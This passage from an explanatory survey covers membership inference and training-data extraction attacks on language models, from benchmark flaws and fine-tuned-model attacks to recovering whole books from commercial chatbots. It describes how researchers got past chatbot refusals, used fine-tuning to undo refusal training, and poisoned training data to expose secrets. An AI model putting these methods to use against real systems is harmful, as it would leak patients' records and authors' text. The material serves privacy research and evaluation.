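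CheckMIABench, presented in July 2026 at ACL, a major language technology conference, avoids this problem by using copies of models saved partway through training. Developers shuffle the training data, so the texts just before and just after any point in the run come from the same distribution. Wang and colleagues used the copy of each Pythia model saved at step 97,000, shortly before the end of its first pass over the data. Texts from earlier steps are members, and texts from the next 1,500 steps are non-members, because that copy had not yet been trained on them. The team did the same with an early 7-billion-weight OLMo model, using the copy saved at step 400,000.

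They first checked that classifiers without access to the model couldn't tell members from non-members, then ran the attacks on 1,000 of each.

| Test | AUC, Pythia 2.8B | True positive rate at 1% false positives | AUC, OLMo 7B | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best query-free classifier | 0.505 | 1.0% | 0.496 | 0.9% |
| Loss | 0.506 | 0.7% | 0.505 | 1.0% |
| zlib | 0.499 | 1.6% | 0.499 | 1.9% |
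| Min-K% | 0.489 | 0.6% | 0.504 | 1.3% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.489 | 1.4% | 0.490 | 0.9% |
| ReCaLL | 0.498 | 1.0% | 0.521 | 1.1% |

ReCaLL measures how the loss changes when other text comes before the passage. None of the results differs significantly from guessing, and the same was true for the four smaller Pythia models. With 1,000 texts in each group, the standard error is about 0.013, so the test could easily miss an attack with a true AUC of 0.52. The members also came from the whole training run so far, including many early texts that later training had probably obscured. Some kinds of text may be more exposed, and Wang and colleagues mention computer code as a likely case. For an average text, though, scores that take little compute do little or no better than guessing.

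### What CAMIA adds

Chang and colleagues attribute the poor results to averaging the loss over the whole text. Their attack, CAMIA, tracks the loss from token to token. They found the clearest difference between members and non-members at the start of a passage, where the model has little context. By the last 100 tokens, both groups had low losses. A member's loss also tends to fall faster as the passage continues, presumably because the model increasingly recognizes the text. CAMIA combines the loss near the beginning with the rate at which the loss declines over the passage, how much it fluctuates, and several other signals.

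In tests on MIMIR with the smallest Pythia model, CAMIA found 23.4% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 12.2% for Min-K% and 6.7% for the plain loss. But on the clean split of CheckMIABench, the plain loss found only 0.6% of members at the same false positive rate on a Pythia model of the same size. Different kinds of text in the two benchmarks may explain some of this gap, but another likely cause is that MIMIR's members and non-members differ in ways other than membership.

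One of CAMIA's adjustments is especially hard to interpret on such data. It divides the loss by token diversity (the number of different tokens in a text divided by the total number). On computer code, with a larger Pythia model, this raised the true positive rate at 1% false positives from 45.9% to 69.8%. But token diversity depends only on the text. If the non-members are more or less repetitive than the members, the adjustment can help separate the groups even if the model leaks nothing. CheckMIABench doesn't include CAMIA, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain on a clean split.

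### Thousands of reference models

Scores that take little compute might fail because they are crude or because there is little to find. Testing which explanation is right required training reference models and using them to run a strong attack on pretrained language models. Hayes and colleagues did this and reported the full results in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, the final version of the 2025 paper discussed earlier.

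The researchers pretrained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion weights, on parts of C4, a public web corpus. The largest experiments drew on a pool of about 100 million texts. Each model trained on a random half of its pool, so members and non-members came from the same distribution. The attack was LiRA, and most experiments used 128 reference models. For each text, 64 of them had trained on it and 64 hadn't. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 256 to 512 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

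The main experiment imitated ordinary pretraining, with one pass over the data and 20 training tokens per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently.

| Weights in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Membership can therefore be detected to some extent, but the AUC stays below 0.7 even for an attack with far more resources than a real attacker would have. The variation in the table probably doesn't mean much. In another experiment, a 140-million-weight model had an AUC of only 0.573 after one pass, which Hayes and colleagues attribute to chance and a different learning rate.

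Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-weight model's training data, only 713 were, and these texts came from a pool in which half were members. If one candidate in a thousand were a member instead, the same evidence would give each of those 1,000 texts about a 0.25% chance of being a member.

The attack was more successful on models trained in less typical ways. In the earlier comparison, a second pass over the data raised the AUC, but at very low false positive rates the attack found slightly fewer members than after the first pass. Ten passes over the full dataset raised the AUC for another model from 0.573 to 0.797. Larger models were also easier to attack when the amount of data was held fixed.

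All of these models are much smaller than commercial ones, and current developers also use much more text per weight. Olmo 2 32B was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, counting repeated text. That is roughly 190 tokens per weight, more than nine times the ratio Hayes and colleagues used. The higher ratio should make any single text harder to detect, but developers repeat the documents they rate highly, which makes those documents easier to detect.

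### Verdicts that depend on the training run

For the final version of their paper, Hayes and colleagues also measured how much the attack's verdict on a single text depends on chance. They trained a 302-million-weight model 127 times on the same 500,000 texts, varying only random factors such as the order of the texts. They attacked all 127 models using the same reference models. Whether a text was in the training data never changed, so a stable attack should give the same verdict on it every time.

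Overall performance was stable, with an AUC of 0.752 that varied by less than 0.01 between runs, but many verdicts on individual texts changed from run to run. At a false positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, meaning that between about 41% and 59% of the runs flagged the text. Including texts with somewhat less even splits raised the share to 39.8%. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct flags were for texts with coin-flip verdicts. One likely reason is that a text may come near the end of one run but near the beginning of another, where later training obscures its effect on the model.

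Hayes and colleagues conclude that such verdicts aren't reliable evidence about the text, which seems too strong for a positive verdict. The attack rarely flagged non-members at all, so they hardly ever had coin-flip verdicts. If half of the runs flag the clinic's letter when it is a member, and 2% would flag it when it isn't, a flag is 25 times as likely for a member. A failure to flag the letter is only weak evidence that it is absent, since that happens half the time even when the letter is in the data. The experiment therefore mainly undermines attempts to clear a developer with a negative verdict, as well as claims that a particular text is or isn't vulnerable in general.

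### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning removes most of the obstacles to membership inference. The dataset is small, the model often reads it several times, and no later training obscures what the model learned from it. If the base model has open weights, an attacker can also use it as the reference model, since it is the same model before it saw the private data.

The usual attack subtracts the target's average loss on a text from the base model's. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) examined how the loss changed on individual tokens, using ten million of them. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with three passes over 10,000 artificial lessons and compared it with the original. The average loss fell by 0.393 on members and 0.331 on non-members. The largest improvements were on terms common throughout the lessons,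 so they were just as large for non-members. In a model fine-tuned on the clinic's letters, "appointment" would presumably behave the same way. Members and non-members differed most clearly on tokens that the model had become worse at predicting, where its loss rose slightly less on members.

A few extreme tokens can overwhelm such a small difference. The team's attack therefore slides a window of a few tokens along the text and counts a vote for membership whenever the fine-tuned model has the lower total loss in the window. The score is the share of votes:

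$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{n-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-w+1}\mathbf{1}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\ell_j^{\text{base}}>\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\ell_j^{\text{tuned}}\right]$$

Here *n* is the length of the text in tokens, *w* is the length of the window, *ℓⱼ* is the loss on token *j*, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The attack averages this over ten window lengths from 2 to 40. Suppose the fine-tuned model's loss is lower in four windows, by 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and higher by 8 in the fifth. The average difference points strongly to a non-member, but four of the five windows point to a member.

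Chen, Du and colleagues took members and non-members from the same datasets, and a classifier that used only the words did no better than guessing at telling them apart. Across eleven datasets, their attack found 14.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier method. The paper gives the attack's average AUC as 0.839 in one place and 0.826 in another, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method. The results depend heavily on the model, as the figures for the artificial lessons show.

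| Fine-tuned model | AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.505 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.833 | 13.5% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.942 | 46.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.961 | 56.6% | 20.9% |

Consider an attacker who has 10,000 letters, 1,000 of which a clinic used for fine-tuning. At the rates for Llama, the attacker could correctly flag about 193 of those 1,000 letters and would wrongly flag only nine of the other 9,000.

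The attack needs the loss on every token of the letter, which many commercial services don't reveal. It also works best with the right base model and a long text. Using GPT-J as the reference for a fine-tuned Pythia model lowered the AUC from 0.833 to 0.673. With only the first 64 tokens of each text, the AUC was 0.606.

### Quizzing the model

*Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) infers membership using only the model's answers. GPT-4 turns each record into four multiple-choice questions, for example about a film's rating, and the attacker counts how many the target model answers correctly. If it gets at least two right, the attacker classifies the record as part of the training data.

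One study tested membership inference on six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It fine-tuned each model on half of a dataset and kept the other half as non-members. All the data dated from after the models' original training. The average AUC was 0.873. GPT-4o was the most vulnerable, with an AUC of 0.985 on a collection of facts about manga series.

One reason not to expect this result elsewhere is that the open models were trained on the data for 100 passes, and one of them for 200, compared with a single pass in pretraining and three in the window-based experiments. Their reported loss ended close to zero, and at that point a model can practically recite its training data.

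The other reason is the attack's low threshold of two correct answers out of four. Each question has four options, so the attack would wrongly flag about 26% of non-members even if the model knew nothing and guessed at random. Requiring four correct answers would reduce that to 0.4%, but only if the model has to guess. Whether a patient is a man or a woman, for example, is easy to tell from the name. Asking the model the same questions before fine-tuning would show how much it can work out without the record.

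### Models trained on patient records

One of the four Pop Quiz datasets contains artificial patient records that list names, hometowns, hospitals, treatments and blood pressure. The average AUC on these records was 0.815, the lowest of the four. GPT-4o wasn't part of this test because OpenAI doesn't allow fine-tuning on sensitive data.

Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, attacked models trained on real medical notes. The models were small and of an older kind that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. The attack compared the target with a single reference model and reached an AUC of 0.90, up from 0.66 for earlier attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it was 51 times as powerful. These results are weak evidence about a large general chatbot whose corpus happens to contain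 a medical letter, but they suggest that a hospital should be careful about releasing a model it has trained on its own records.

### Pooling evidence over a whole dataset

A publisher usually wants to know whether a developer used its archive, and may not care about any particular article. Dataset inference answers this question by combining weak evidence from many texts. It compares the average score of the suspect texts with that of similar texts the developer can't have used, such as unpublished drafts.

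A score with an AUC of 0.55 is nearly useless on single articles. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the averages for members and non-members differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. With 1,000 independent articles in each group, that difference is four times its standard error and would hardly ever arise by chance. At an AUC of 0.505, closer to what the low-compute scores reached on CheckMIABench, the publisher would need about 100,000 articles in each group for the same certainty.

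*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) combined many easily computed scores in this way. The combined scores distinguished training data from held-out data for different parts of the Pile, with p-values below 0.1 and no false positives. That threshold is lenient, since about one in ten datasets not used in training would pass it by chance.

Dataset inference depends even more than single-text tests on the two groups coming from the same distribution, because pooling magnifies every small difference between them, whether or not training caused it. If the unpublished drafts contain more typing errors than the finished articles, a large enough archive will produce overwhelming statistical evidence that the developer trained on it, even if the developer never did. The patient can't use dataset inference, because she has only one letter.

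### The O'Reilly books

In a well-known study, *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested whether OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on paywalled books from O'Reilly Media, a technical book publisher that one of them founded. The model had to pick a real passage from a book from a set that also contained paraphrases. Using 34 books, they report an AUROC (another name for AUC) of 82% for paywalled text.

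Members and non-members came from different distributions, because the suspected members were books published before the model's training data ended and the non-members were books published later. The same design made WikiMIA unreliable. Newer technical books cover newer software, so GPT-4o might be worse at identifying their real passages simply because its training data contained less about the subject.

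The paper addresses this objection by giving the same test to GPT-4o mini, a smaller model whose training data ended at the same time. GPT-4o mini scored about 50%, so the newer passages can't be harder for every model. This is useful evidence, but a larger model could still benefit from background knowledge that a smaller one lacks. A better control would be a model as capable as GPT-4o that certainly never trained on the books, but outsiders don't have such a model.

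An AUC also doesn't give the false positive rate at the threshold someone would use to make an accusation. And 34 books are too few to measure a low rate. If half of them were non-members, wrongly flagging one would give a false positive rate of about 6%. With an even split and one score per book, the margin of error on the 82% would be about plus or minus 15 percentage points. The result is a good reason to ask OpenAI for its training records, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular book.

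## Recovering training text from a deployed model

A membership test requires the text being tested. Someone who has only the opening lines of the clinic's letter would need extraction, which means getting the model to produce the rest. How often this works depends on the model, how many copies of the text were in its training data, and what counts as success.

### The 50-token test

The standard test uses 100 tokens from a document known to be in the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The model uses greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, so the same opening always gets the same continuation. Fifty tokens (about 38 words) is the shortest output that researchers tend to accept as evidence, according to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues in *How much more extraction risk do we find*. The test suits base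 models because they continue the text they are given, whereas a chatbot that receives half a sentence will usually reply to it.

Shorter outputs are unreliable evidence of memorization because many of them are easy to guess. In the Wikipedia test from the first section, the model completed non-members about a quarter as often as members when it had to produce only ten tokens. A prompt can also make a model produce text it was never trained on. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tried a method that searches for a short prompt to make the model produce a chosen sentence. On Llama 2 13B, it worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after Meta trained the model.

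Their remedy is to score each candidate text alongside *N* similar texts that the model can't have trained on, called controls:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate}}{N+1}$$

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate, *p* is 0.005. An investigator who claims memorization only when *p* is 0.01 or less will wrongly flag at most 1% of non-members. This holds only if the controls resemble the candidate in everything but membership, a condition that many membership benchmarks failed to meet. With 999 controls, the smallest possible *p* is 0.001, so the test can't support a false positive rate below 0.1%.

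### Probabilities and near misses

Chatbots usually don't decode greedily. They choose at random among the likely tokens, so a model might produce a memorized passage in one attempt out of seven and still fail the standard test. Probabilistic extraction measures that chance directly, by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the continuation:

$$\Pr(\text{continuation}\mid\text{opening})=\prod_{t=51}^{100}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

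The tester runs the model once over the whole passage and reads off all 50 probabilities, without generating any text. Researchers often count a passage as extracted if the product of these probabilities is at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it seems. If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the product is only 0.5%, and reaching 0.1% takes about 87% per token, or a loss of 0.14.

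Counting only exact matches still misses near-verbatim text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The most probable continuation from Llama 1 13B ends in an ellipsis where the book has a period, so the model fails the standard test. The exact text has a probability of 14.3%. Including every continuation within five token edits of it (insertions, deletions or substitutions) raises the probability to at least 71.6%.

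The probabilities of all those variants are impractical to add up directly, because more than a trillion continuations differ from the original in two tokens or fewer. The team instead used beam search, which builds many continuations at once and keeps the 20 most probable at each step. Memorized text and its close variants are probable enough that they tend to remain at the end. Adding up the probabilities of the remaining continuations that are close enough to the original gives a lower bound on the true total. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 continuations, while a reliable estimate from random sampling could require 100,000.

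The team applied all four versions of the test to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of Olmo 2 32B.

| | Greedy decoding | Probability of at least 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Within five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The most lenient version of the test found four times as many passages as the standard one, but still found almost nothing in Wikipedia entries written after training. Whether a near match is good enough depends on the text. Many of the differences were in spacing, spelling or punctuation, which hardly matter in a novel, but a single edit to the clinic's letter could change the dose or the name of the drug.

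### Two hundred books

Average rates hide large differences between texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They chose half of the books at random and half for reasons such as popularity or a role in a lawsuit. For each book, they moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and calculated each model's probability of generating the second half from the first. A book's coverage is the share of its text that lies in at least one passage whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

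Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of about 0.6% on random passages from Books3, but it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The table compares the Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books.

| Model | Harry Potter, at least 1% | Harry Potter, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
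|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the corpus doesn't determine whether a model memorizes it. Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*. Coverage also differed between models of similar size. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B.

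Coverage can be low partly because the prompt is short. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token openings. Longer openings don't produce matches by themselves. For a novel published in 2025, after the model's training, coverage stayed at zero except for the copyright notice.

High coverage means someone who already has half of the book could recover the other half in pieces. For Harry Potter, the team gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of chapter one. They used beam search and added the next chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped. This produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book, with a similarity to the original of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

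These results are weak evidence of whether the patient's letter could be recovered. Text from popular books is on many websites, in quotations and pirated copies, while the letter was on one page for a few months.

### From GPT-2 to commercial chatbots

In 2021, researchers recovered people's names and addresses from GPT-2, the first well-known extraction of training data from a large language model, according to *The Model's Language Matters* (2025). In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training text with simple, repetitive inputs that bypassed its safety training. They had no access to OpenAI's corpus, so they counted an output only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used. The longest exact match was just over 4,000 characters.

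In *Extracting books from production language models*, which also describes that earlier work, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked for more. The results below are for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Attempts needed to get past refusals | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
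|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The share recovered is a score called near-verbatim recall. A program finds the blocks of text that the output and the book have in common, in the same order. It joins blocks separated by no more than two words and discards any with fewer than 20 matching words. Then it joins blocks up to ten words apart and discards any with fewer than 100. The score is the number of matching words left, divided by the number of words in the book:

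$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{matching words in blocks of at least 100}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

Paraphrases don't count toward the score, and neither does a famous sentence on its own. The score can also miss genuine passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order. It doesn't account for anything else the model wrote, so output with high recall may still contain extra or repeated text. Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby*, for example, scored 97.5% but repeated long stretches of the novel.

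The percentages can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorized, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and reported the best run. GPT-4.1's score is low because it refused to continue after the first chapter, and a refusal doesn't show what the weights contain. The team also mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. Even so, most attempts on the 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Claude reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them in copyright, but none of the models continued *The Duchess War*, a less famous romance novel. They also all failed on a novel published after their training, which they could not have memorized.

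The team reported the procedure to the companies in September 2025 and found that it still worked on some of the systems 90 days later. All four models are now old, so the figures are better evidence of what can get past refusals and filters than of what current chatbots will output.

### Fine-tuning as a way in

Customers can fine-tune some commercial models on their own data, and this can undo the training that makes a model refuse to recite training text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to expand short summaries of scenes into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books not in the fine-tuning data and generated 100 versions of each passage.

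Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.4% of a book's words, never more than 26 in a row. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, the three models reproduced an average of 48.5% of the words in books by other authors, and the longest exact passage was over 460 words long.

That average should be read with caution, because it counts any match of five or more words in any of the 100 versions. Of the words counted, 76.6% were in matches of only five to nine words, many of which a good writer of English might produce by chance. Only 5.6% were in matches of more than 50 words, or about 3% of the average book. But these long matches cover much more of some books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's children's novel *Coraline* in matches of more than 50 words.

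To find out why fine-tuning had this effect, the team varied the fine-tuning data and tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Machine-written stories, used for the same task, produced only a slight rise in short matches and almost no long ones, so learning to expand summaries can't explain the recall by itself. Liu and colleagues (ICML) conclude that fine-tuning on text a model saw in pretraining reactivates what it memorized then. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because machine-written stories differ from novels in style as well as in whether the model has trained on them before, and the team ran the comparison on only one book.

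Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both as a base model and as a chatbot, provides evidence that the text was there before fine-tuning and that chatbot training had mostly hidden it without removing it. On the books tested, the base model reproduced up to 92% by the same measure. The chatbot reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised that to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

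Liu and colleagues also searched two web corpora, totaling more than 8 trillion tokens, for the 50 longest passages recovered from each book. About 61% of the passages did not appear word for word in either corpus. They found many of these when they ignored case and punctuation, but about 13% of the passages longer than 150 words were still missing. The models may therefore have trained on complete copies of some books, although websites outside the two corpora could have supplied the text.

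An attacker would need both permission to fine-tune the model and a summary of the missing text. The researchers made their summaries from the books. Anyone can find a summary of a novel online, but a stranger who could summarize the clinic's letter would already know most of what it says.

### When extraction and membership disagree

Hayes and colleagues also took the 1,000 texts that LiRA had rated most likely to be in the training data and ran probabilistic extraction on the 713 that were actually in it. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting the easiest of these.

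LiRA tests whether a text is more probable than it would be if the model had not trained on it, while extraction works only if the text is probable in absolute terms. In the earlier LiRA example, the clinic's letter had a loss of 2.1, which suggested that the model had trained on it. But at that loss per token, the chance of generating a given 50-token passage is *e*<sup>−105</sup>, or less than one in 10<sup>45</sup>.

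Sensitive measurements can detect memorized text that will never appear in an output. Cooper and colleagues compared books with matched controls and found that Llama 3.1 70B's probability of generating a passage could be as low as 10<sup>−21</sup>, and for some books 10<sup>−27</sup>, and still be too high to be explained by the text's predictability. They propose calling a text extractable only if it is memorized and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

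A model can also complete passages from a book it wasn't trained on. Phi 4 wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books, but when Cooper and colleagues tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it completed a few passages. These were quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, that almost certainly appeared elsewhere in its training data.

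### Using membership scores to recover text

Membership scores can help an attacker who has generated many possible endings for a letter decide which, if any, is real. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) tested several scores for confirming recovered text. Min-K%, which uses only the least probable tokens, did best, with an AUC of 0.839, but the model's plain probability for the text did almost as well, at 0.826. At a false positive rate of 5%, Min-K% confirmed 38.3% of the genuine recoveries.

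These results look surprisingly good for scores that were close to guessing on pretrained models, probably because the task is easier. The scores have to distinguish training text from the model's own mistakes rather than from other real documents, and a model tends to assign lower probability to text it makes up. Scoring only the generated ending also helped. Including the opening lowered the AUC for Min-K% to 0.682, presumably because the attacker already had the opening and it was no evidence of whether the ending was right.

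Ranking a model's finished outputs can't recover a training text if none of the outputs match it. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, found that about 90% of training sequences were only partly memorized. The model ranked most of the correct tokens first but got some wrong, and one wrong token can change everything generated after it. Their method, membership decoding, applies a membership test at every generation step. It compares the target model's token probabilities with those of a reference model and favors the token whose probability increased most from the target's training.

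Suppose after "the patient came out in", the target gives "a" probability 0.40 and "hives" 0.35, while the reference model gives them 0.45 and 0.05. Greedy decoding picks "a", but membership decoding would pick "hives" because it is seven times as probable in the target as in the reference model.

The method recovered some ten-token endings in which greedy decoding would have gotten one or two tokens wrong. The gain is modest, but ten tokens are enough for a phone number or a diagnosis. The attacker needs a genuine opening (more than 100 tokens in the experiments), a reference model with the same tokenizer, and the probabilities of the target's top 20 or so tokens at each step. A service that returns only text would block the attack in this form.

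### Attackers who can add training data

An attacker who can add text to a model's training data, rather than only query or fine-tune the finished model, can make other people's records easier to recover. To test this in *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) planted a canary, a random six-digit number, in a collection of Wikipedia text. After training, the attacker ranked all million possible numbers by the probability the model assigned them. The correct number had a median rank of 9,018 when the attacker added nothing to the training data, and 230 when the attacker added 64 sentences.

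Researchers often express such a rank as exposure, measured in bits:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of possible secrets})-\log_2(\text{rank of the true secret})$$

The added sentences raised the exposure from 6.8 to 12.1 bits, out of a maximum of 19.9. That leaves about 230 guesses, which is too many for a login page that locks after ten but few enough to check by hand.

The attacker in this experiment didn't know the secret. Even an attacker who knew a record couldn't test its membership by adding copies of it, because the model would then memorize the record whether or not it was in the original data. The attacker instead needs to make the model's behavior depend more on the target's presence in that data. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a simple classifier that labels a record by a majority vote among the most similar training records. The attacker adds records that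 balance the vote so closely that the target's presence decides it. Neural networks can't be manipulated this perfectly, but the same principle applies. On CIFAR-10 photographs, eight added examples raised the share of members that an attack found from 7% to 59%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The attacker has to get text into the right dataset before training and query the model afterward. They must also know the secret's format and be able to rank the candidates, for example by token probability.

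*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that aims to make the model output the secret itself. The attack adds decoy records that look like the target but contain other values, and it raises the model's loss on those values while ordinary training lowers the loss on the real record. Learning the general pattern of such records can't produce both effects, so the model memorizes the one real value. The attack's success rates depend on what the attacker controls.

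| What the attacker controls | Highest share of secrets recovered from language models |
|---|---|
| The training data and the loss function | 100% |
| Part of the training data only | 86% |
| One participant in federated learning | 100% |

The attack in the second row is the most worrying because it requires no access to the training process. The attacker still needs to know the form of the target record and have a substitute model with the same architecture as the victim's. In the formal description, the attacker also draws the decoys from values close to the secret. An attacker who doesn't know the secret could do this only if "close" covers the whole range of possible values, as in the paper's opening example, where the decoys contain random values.

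Training with differential privacy stopped the models from writing the secrets, but Al Mamun and colleagues could still recover them by computing the loss on many candidates and looking for the one whose loss rose most when they changed a digit. They report that this worked at privacy settings that kept the model useful. The result is consistent with the mathematics of differential privacy, which only limits leakage, and a limit loose enough to preserve accuracy can leave room for an attack.

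An attacker could also tamper with a base model and publish it for others to fine-tune. If a clinic trained such a model on patient letters, the attacker would have to query the finished model or obtain its weights to recover text from the letters, but would not need access to the letters themselves or the training run. The federated experiment is similar, since an honest participant trains on private records starting from weights the attacker helped shape. However, a malicious participant can interfere again in later rounds, while changes to a published base model would have to survive everything the clinic did to it afterward.

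## Proving that a model was trained on particular data

A publisher that sues a developer for training on its text has to convince a judge that the training happened. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that membership tests cannot prove this for a large commercial model, however much the tests improve. Stronger kinds of proof exist, but most of them work only if the owner marked the data before publishing it.

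### The missing false positive rate

In this argument, an accusation is a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the developer trained on its whole corpus except the clinic's letter, and the accuser has to show that the model's behavior would be very unlikely if that were true.

1. Proof requires a known, low false positive rate. If the model's loss on the letter is 1.2, a judge needs to know how often a model that never trained on the letter would have a loss that low.
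2. Measuring that rate requires models that never trained on the letter but are otherwise like the accused one. The direct method is to repeat the training run many times without the letter and count how often the loss falls to 1.2.
3. No such models exist for a large commercial system. Outsiders don't know the rest of the corpus or the training procedure, and retraining would cost too much even if they did.

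An accuser therefore can't state the false positive rate. Published tests instead score the one available model on other texts that it can't have trained on, which measures something else. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose that models not trained on the letter have a loss on it of either 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on chance events in training, and a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. An accuser who flags any loss below 0.5 could test a thousand other texts, get no false alarms and report a false positive rate of zero, even though the true rate for the letter is 50%.

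Choosing the other texts is also difficult. Newer texts differ from older ones in ways unrelated to training, as the WikiMIA benchmark showed. One attempted fix is to compare texts from just before and just after a model's training cutoff. For OpenLLaMA, an open model with data up to February 2023, researchers used scientific papers from the month before and the month after, and simple classifiers couldn't tell the two groups apart. But the cutoff only shows when the newest data was collected. If the developer had copied the paper archive a year earlier, none of the papers from the month before the cutoff would be in the training data, even if thousands of older ones were. Texts from after the cutoff might also have been used in training. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that its training data may include some material from after the official date.

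Dataset inference uses unpublished drafts for comparison instead, but drafts are usually less polished than the final version. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Even if J. K. Rowling had chosen at random between the names Harry Potter and Leo Osborne, a model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the novels would assign the published text a higher probability than the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, because Wikipedia mentions Harry Potter so often. A fair comparison would require a model trained on the web of a world in which she had published the other version.

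### Close neighbors of members

A test with a low overall false positive rate can still be unreliable for the records it flags. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, studied image classifiers and found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. The false positive rate on these neighbors was up to several thousand times higher than on the dataset as a whole. They found neighbors in other public datasets, generated them with another model, or altered a non-member until the classifier's internal representation of it was close to that of a member. When a classifier represents two images almost identically, its outputs for them are also almost identical, so an attack that uses only the outputs can't tell them apart.

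Standard evaluations did not reveal the problem because the training examples that attacks identify with confidence tend to be unusual, and a small dataset seldom contains anything similar to them.

Rezaei and Liu imagine how this would go in court. An auditor gives the judge a list of records that the test flagged, along with evidence that its false positive rate is low. The developer responds with many similar records that everyone agrees are non-members, perhaps because they are newer than the model. The test flags many of those too, and the judge dismisses the case. The developer can use this defense without knowing which attack the auditor used.

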